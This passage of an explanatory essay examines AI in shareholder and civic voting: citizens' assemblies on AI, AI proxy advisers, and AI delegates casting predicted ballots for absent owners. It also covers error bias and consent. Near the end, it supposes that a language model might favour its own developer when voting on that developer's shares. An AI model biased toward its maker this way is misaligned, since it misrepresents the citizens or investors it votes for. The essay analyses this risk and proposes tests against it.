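One Project, an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, sets out a far more ambitious plan in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. In its proposed Global AI Assembly (GAIA), citizens drawn by lot would decide what AI should be for, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth it produces. A technical body answerable to them would turn their decisions into standards, and local assemblies would handle local matters such as data centres. The public would also hold governing stakes in large AI companies.

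The argument for doing this globally is that a rule binding every company would let them all slow down without losing ground to their rivals, which none of them could do alone. One Project expects existing governments to do most of the enforcement through chip controls, regulation, taxes and the votes attached to public shares. China would not have to join, since a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips.

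Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. One Project's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which answers to its member governments. GAIA's citizens would instead instruct governments, and the few that control the chips could refuse. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping" to set AI rules. That is weaker than support for letting a mostly foreign panel set the rules itself.

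A fair global lottery would also be hard to run. For Germany's assembly on nutrition, organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters through no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident an equal chance. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains why the standard method from survey research did not fit. Many countries have much less reliable population records than Germany.

### Consent, framing and ignored results

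People who are not drawn never agreed to let the panel decide for them, and they cannot vote its members out. Giving everyone an equal chance of a seat is fair, but it does not mean they consented. Hart and colleagues would let investors opt out even after seeing the guidelines, though large investors might then lobby the assembly first and leave if they lose. Nobody can opt out of a rule for all AI systems. *From Clicks to Consensus* nevertheless proposes that panels consent to uses of data on a community's behalf. This is easier to defend when compared with current practice, in which people consent by ticking a box without reading the terms.

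Organisers can also steer a panel by choosing the question, the briefing and the experts. Members sometimes resist. Economists urged France's climate convention of 150 citizens to support a carbon tax, which President Emmanuel Macron also favoured, but the members rejected it as unfair to the poor. Steering is harder when members set the agenda and call their own experts. The companies in Stanford's forum could start by letting participants add questions.

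The people who commission a panel can ignore it. The French convention's recommendations were not binding, although One Project describes them that way. Macron promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he and parliament rejected or weakened many of them. In Norway, seven non-profits convened 56 citizens in 2025 to discuss the country's oil fund. Parliament received their 19 recommendations but had not promised to act on them.

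A binding mandate would solve this, but it would give the final decision to a few dozen people whom nobody can remove. It suits narrow questions best, such as how a fund should vote on a particular type of proposal. For broader questions, a company could promise in advance to either adopt each recommendation or explain by a fixed date why it refused, much as the Dutch board did.

A final vote by everyone is the best answer to the problem of consent. Ireland held referendums on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018 after panels had recommended change, and both passed with turnout above 60%. In British Columbia, a panel of 160 citizens proposed a new electoral system in 2004. Nearly 58% of voters supported it the next year, but it failed because the government had required 60%.

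Owners are much less likely to vote than Irish citizens are. About 1% of the Dutch fund's members took part in its vote, although the organisers invited a sample and reweighted the answers to match the membership. A vote on every recommendation would often return the decision to an active minority. As a compromise based on Hamburg's rule for overturning a referendum, a panel's recommendation could take effect after three months unless 2.5% of owners demanded a vote on it. Owners who were content could then do nothing without blocking the recommendation, though opponents in a fund with a million members would have to collect 25,000 signatures.

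## AI systems that vote for absent people

A panel of 150 owners leaves everyone else out of the decision. An AI system could in principle give every absent owner a vote at very little cost, in one of three ways. An AI adviser recommends a vote, and a person decides whether to follow it. A predictive system estimates how an absent person would have voted, and the organisation counts the estimate as a ballot. An AI deliberator also writes opinions and ranks compromises on the person's behalf. Large investors already use AI for advice, while prediction and deliberation are still experimental.

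### JPMorgan's replacement for proxy advisers

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm told staff that it would stop using proxy advisers in the United States (Reuters, *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, 2026). The division manages more than $7 trillion for clients (Torrenzano, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, 2026). It replaced ISS and Glass Lewis with Proxy IQ, an internal AI tool that analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, 2026). These recommendations are advice, since the managers can presumably reject them.

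In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026), company director Jane Sadowsky argues that AI makes judgement less visible by shifting the important choices to the people who choose a system's data, decide how much each factor counts and set the rules for overriding it. Researchers who compared Glass Lewis's votes for Vanguard investors with its written guidelines found hundreds of votes they couldn't explain. Outsiders would find it much harder to make that comparison with a private tool.

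### Four language models and nearly 50 proxy fights

In a proxy fight, an activist investor nominates candidates to replace some or all of a company's directors. In a "split", each side gets at least one seat. Kekst CNC, a consultancy that advises on communications in proxy fights, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in nearly 50 fights from 2023 to 2025. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (Estin, Capuano and Fallati, 2026) reports the results.

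| | For management | Split | For the activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| ISS, three-year average | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| Actual results | 59% | 27% | 14% |

In the contests put to the models, the models backed management 37% of the time, while the consultancy's chart shows one adviser doing so 50% of the time and the other 31%. The models look far more favourable to activists when compared with the advisers' averages, but those averages cover a different set of contests. The comparison with actual results is more reliable, though results show only what shareholders chose, which may not have been the wiser choice.

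The models were also inconsistent. When the consultancy repeated identical questions at different times and from different places, the same model changed its recommendation at least once in 38% of contests. The models often relied on the firms they might replace. Their most common reason was ISS's or Glass Lewis's support for the board, which appeared in 71% of the recommendations for management. That reason would no longer be available if every investor dropped the advisers.

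Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the models cited, while leading business media made up 6%. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies and activists should issue more releases to "flood the zone". A shareholder who asks a chatbot for independent advice may therefore get a summary of the views of whichever side published more.

Nobody had given the models a voting policy. Ervine (2026), in *Proxy Voting*, thinks the results may best indicate what an individual shareholder would get from a chatbot. She quotes the founder of Pennant AI, who objects that the share of votes for activists is "the wrong scoreboard" and that an AI system should faithfully reflect its client's own policy. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to more flattering tests based on share prices, because a rise in the share price doesn't show that the model voted as a particular owner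 wanted. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026), for example, found that share prices reacted better to results in line with a machine-learning model's recommendations than to those in line with ISS's.

### A proposal to model every investor

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose a language model that would learn each fund investor's preferences and estimate how that investor would vote on every proposal. Their paper is a design and a research plan. They collected no votes and tested no model, so they report no accuracy figure or comparison with a simpler method.

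Under the plan, investors would describe their background and views, preferably with reasons. The fund could put this information in the model's prompt or use it to train the model further. Let vᵢ be investor i's share of the money in the fund, and πᵢ the estimated probability that the investor supports a proposal. The fund's estimate of total support is

Σ vᵢπᵢ

The fund could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the majority side. Fulay and colleagues would also let the fund round each probability to a yes or a no first, which can change the result. Suppose three investors hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 40%, 90% and 80%. The formula gives 59% support. With rounding, the largest investor counts as a no and the other two as yes, so support falls to 40%.

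Researchers could test the design by asking investors to vote on real proposals and comparing their votes with the model's predictions. A useful baseline would be to guess that every investor agrees with the fund manager. If the model were no more accurate than that, the fund would gain nothing from it.

### Delegates that learn from past votes

In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) used simulated voters to study perpetual voting, in which the same group makes a long series of decisions and special rules stop the majority from winning every time. Each group had a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, so a proportional share for the minority would be 15 wins over 50 decisions.

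In each round, the 20 voters chose among five options, each with scores on five features, such as cost. Every voter gave the features fixed personal weights and approved the options whose weighted total, plus a little random noise, passed a threshold. When a voter was absent, an artificial delegate used a form of logistic regression to estimate the voter's weights and threshold from their earlier ballots, then voted accordingly. The researchers averaged the results of 100 runs.

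They measured fairness in three ways:

- the longest dry spell, meaning the most rounds in a row in which a voter disliked the result
- inequality of influence, where a voter gets more credit for a result that few others approved
- quota compliance, or whether voters got their way about as often as the support for their choices justified

Absence did the most damage under two rules, Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, which track how often each voter has won. Perpetual Consensus adds one to a voter's weight after each disappointing result and counts absent voters as disappointed. Someone who starts with a weight of 1 and misses ten rounds comes back with a weight of 11. Under ordinary approval voting, absence sometimes made results fairer, probably because the minority could win when enough of the majority stayed away.

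Delegates brought dry spells and inequality of influence close to their full-turnout levels, although quota compliance fell slightly for the two rules that absence had damaged most. They helped until voters missed more than about half the rounds. When absence was very high, the delegates had too few ballots to learn from.

Most absent owners are well past that point. Individuals voted only about a quarter of their ExxonMobil shares in 2025, and most electric cooperatives have turnout below 10%. The simulation was also an easy test, because the voters never changed their minds and decided by much the same formula that the delegates used to imitate them. Delegates of this kind seem most useful for a committee whose members occasionally miss a meeting.

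### Replacing real voters in Aarau

Evangelos Pournaras, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, claims in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) that AI represents abstainers more effectively under proportional voting rules. His evidence comes from an earlier study, *Generative AI voting* (2024), in which Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras created more than 50,000 AI voters across 363 voting scenarios, based on US national elections and a budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. The simulation of sealed delegation also used ballots from Aarau.

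The prompt for each AI voter described a real person's background and, where available, their political interests and the kinds of projects they favoured. The researchers used six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with a small neural network trained to predict ballots. They compared options in pairs and scored each AI ballot by how often it ranked the same option higher as the person's real ballot did.

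| Vote | Average match with individual voters |
|---|---|
| US elections, two choices | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey before the vote | 28.0% |
| Aarau, actual vote on 33 projects | 5.7% |

The neural network did slightly better than the language models. Newer models may well do better, but they would still lack any preferences an absent owner never shared. Information about each person seems to matter more than the choice of model. Leaving out people's project preferences reduced the match by 18.1%, while the best of three leading language models in the study beat the worst by only 7.85%.

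The AI voters' group results matched the real ones much better than their individual ballots did, especially under proportional rules. The usual rule, called utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that voter supported. If 100 voters share 50,000 francs, each controls 500, so 20 people can fund a 10,000-franc playground even if the other 80 don't vote for it. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which is also proportional, the AI voters' winning projects matched the real ones by about 70% on average.

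To study abstention, the researchers used survey answers to identify voters with low political engagement, poor digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots and put AI ballots in their place. In one group of 252 voters, 126 were disengaged, and AI ballots replaced 94 of theirs. The voting method of equal shares then recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full-turnout result than it did when the voters removed and replaced were chosen at random. The corresponding figures were 40% for people with poor digital skills and 25% for people with little trust in institutions.

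These percentages compare disengaged voters with random ones, so they don't mean that AI restored half of the original result. On average, replacing the likely abstainers brought back 1.7 projects that had wrongly lost because of absent voters and removed one that had wrongly won. The proportional rules recovered about 7.5% more than the usual rule, or 6.7% more with the number of winners held equal.

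Equal shares also reduces the effect of absent voters without AI. With 80% of voters missing, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same, because cheap projects need few supporters. So an organisation worried about absent voters could start by changing its voting rule, at least when it is dividing a budget. That option doesn't exist for a merger or the election of a single director.

The "abstainers" in this study had all voted and answered a survey, so the researchers could check the AI ballots. People who never vote or answer surveys may be harder to predict. Pournaras concludes that "participation is irreplaceable".

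### How a 98% accurate system can reverse a vote

Suppose an AI system casts ballots for a million absent owners, of whom 510,000 support a proposal. If the system is right about 90% of them and its mistakes are independent and equally likely for supporters and opponents, it records about 51,000 supporters as opponents and 49,000 opponents as supporters. The total is about 508,000 yes votes, give or take a few hundred, so the proposal still passes.

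Now suppose the mistakes lean one way.

| Accuracy | Yes recorded as no | No recorded as yes | Yes votes recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51,000 | 49,000 | 508,000 | Passes |
| 90% | 60,000 | 40,000 | 490,000 | Fails |
| 98% | 20,000 | 0 | 490,000 | Fails |

More generally, let s be true support, u the share of all owners whose yes the system records as a no, and v the share whose no it records as a yes. Then

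recorded support = s − u + v

accuracy = 1 − u − v

A high accuracy figure can't show that a system will get a close vote right, because accuracy reflects the total number of mistakes and the result depends on how many more of them favor one side than the other. At the 84.5% match in the US elections, if 60% of the mistakes favored the losing side, its support would rise by 3.1 percentage points, enough to reverse a 53–47 result.

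When one model votes for a million people, its mistakes are likely to push many votes in the same direction, because misreading a proposal affects everyone it represents. That direction can change from one proposal to the next, so a system that looks unbiased on average over a hundred votes may still be badly wrong on each of them. Mistakes were also spread unevenly across the population in the US elections, where Majumdar and colleagues found that the AI ballots matched white voters less well than other voters.

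An organisation can measure the lean, u − v, by collecting real ballots from randomly chosen owners and comparing them with the system's predictions. It can then correct the total. If the system is 90% accurate, 1,000 ballots give an estimate to within about 2 percentage points, and about 3,800 give one to within 1 point. Without AI, 1,000 ballots would estimate support to within 3.1 points, so the AI system makes the estimate more precise, but the organisation still needs the sample. However, it is hard to get a random sample of owners to respond, as the Dutch pension fund found.

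### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users (*HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It looks for open discussions at intervals the user sets and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion, ranks the consensus statements that other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs, and updates the winner whenever a ranking changes.

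By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. The agents' opinions were too alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in content, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike. The models' usual way of answering a question may be displacing what the notes say about the user.

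Shared habits like these could produce the mistakes that don't cancel out. Letting owners choose among several AI providers might help less than expected, since the outside agents on Habermolt presumably used a wider range of models and still sounded the same.

Users also rarely corrected their agents. The site emailed users weekly about an action that might misrepresent them, yet only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, which is also how directors of electric cooperatives explain members not voting, but inaction alone doesn't show satisfaction. Correcting an agent's notes affected only future discussions. Users had to find and edit each earlier opinion based on the same mistake, so more active agents left them more to correct.

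The site's consensus statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. The judges also rated them well, compared with statements from other methods, for how they represented the agents' users. However, the researchers did not ask the users themselves, and a statement that suits everyone is easier to find when the agents have already made everyone sound alike.

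### Consent, instructions and withdrawal

Majumdar and colleagues say that AI should not represent people who abstain on purpose, only those who want to take part but face some obstacle. A list of absent owners doesn't show who belongs to which group, so an organisation should cast AI ballots only for people who have asked for them. But this rule would leave out many of the owners the technology is meant to help. Only a few per cent of Vanguard's investors picked a voting policy from a list of five, and teaching an AI system one's views takes longer.

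Owners also need to decide what kind of proxy they want. A system that predicts how someone would vote today resembles an instructed proxy. Fulay and colleagues hope for a system that could also predict how people would vote if they had more time and knowledge. Such a system would be closer to a free delegate, because it could vote against an owner's stated view based on a prediction that the owner would agree after more study. Nobody can check that prediction against a real vote, since the better-informed owner doesn't exist. Showing the owner the argument and asking whether it persuades them would be safer.

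The right to withdraw is of little use after a meeting, when the votes are final. Fulay and colleagues want systems to notify owners of each decision and the reasons for it. The notice should arrive at least a week before voting closes and include a button to change the vote. For important decisions, such as a merger, the system could vote only if the owner confirms. The AI would then cast fewer votes where mistakes do the most harm, but unvoted shares would in effect count against a proposal that needs a majority of all shares.

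### Audits and legal responsibility

An auditor needs the owner's instructions, the exact version of the model, the documents it used and the ballot it cast. A written explanation is not enough, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for either vote. The auditor should also run each question many times, because the models in Kekst's study often changed their answers. If the answer keeps changing, the system should ask the owner or abstain.

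Sadowsky describes how an error might go unnoticed. Before an election of directors, an AI system could confuse a company's chair with an executive of the same name who was involved in a scandal elsewhere. The company would see only the lost votes. She writes that there is no general procedure for appealing such a vote, although the asset manager may ultimately be responsible.

A fund manager that uses an AI system to vote should be responsible for how it votes. The manager already has a legal duty to its investors, while the AI system has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. The manager should not be able to escape that duty by blaming a supplier's model. Fulay and colleagues warn that the law on such duties is uncertain when algorithms vote. For people who own shares directly, an open-ended AI proxy might also conflict with the rule that normally limits a proxy to one annual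 meeting. ExxonMobil obtained assurances from regulators before it offered standing voting instructions, and an AI service would probably need similar assurances.

### When a company's model votes on the company

A public fund that owns shares in several AI companies might use a language model to estimate how citizens want those shares voted. If one of those companies made the model, its own product would influence how the fund votes its shares in that company. Fund managers could face the same problem even with custom voting tools, which Estin and colleagues expect to rely on the major models.

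A model might learn to favour its maker without any deliberate rigging, either from the maker's own publications or from training that discourages criticism of the company. Even a small bias could matter. If the system casts ballots for a million citizens and wrongly records 2% of them as votes for the board instead of against it, the margin shifts by 40,000 votes. None of the experiments described here tested whether models favour their makers.

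A fund could test a model for bias by giving it the same proposal many times, changing only the name of the company. If the model supports a pay plan at its maker but opposes an identical plan elsewhere, it should not vote on either. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the model was neutral, because it might recognise its maker from other details. The simplest rule is to bar a developer's models from votes on that developer. Models from its competitors also have a conflict of interest, so the fund might use an openly published model from an organisation with no stake in the result, or leave these few votes to a panel chosen by lot.

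Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so a biased model could hardly change a general vote there today. Such a model could matter more after the founders' special share lapses, or at a company without a controlling owner.

### Wider participation or an imitation of it

The best argument for AI proxies is that the alternative is often no representation. Most small investors do nothing now, so AI proxies would displace little participation. An organised minority of 9.1% of owners can win when only 10% of its opponents vote, but it would lose if AI ballots accurately represented the opponents who stayed away. Investors could also express combinations of views that no ready-made policy offers, such as support for climate proposals except in the industry where they work. Fulay and colleagues think that explanations of unexpected votes might draw people into company affairs.

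Casting ballots for absent owners could reduce turnout among those who do vote. Suppose 50,000 of a million owners vote, and an AI system casts the other 950,000 ballots. Under the earlier assumptions about a close contest, the chance that one person's vote decides the result falls from about one in 6,250 to one in 125,000. Predicted ballots outnumber those of the people who voted by 19 to 1, and these people have even less reason to vote next time.

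People who let an AI vote for them can also miss what deliberation is supposed to teach them. Members of the Dutch pension panel changed their reasons after three days of discussion, but a Habermolt user can be absent from a whole debate and learn nothing from it. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort decisions while "creating the appearance of broad participation". Proxies have already created that appearance without AI in Taicang, where officials reported 99.4% turnout.

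For now, the evidence supports using AI to explain proposals and suggest votes to people who then decide for themselves. Having AI cast predicted votes might be acceptable on routine questions for owners who have asked for it, if the organisation checks the predictions against a random sample. The organisation should publish the AI ballots separately from the ballots people cast themselves, and should not count the AI ballots towards the quorum.
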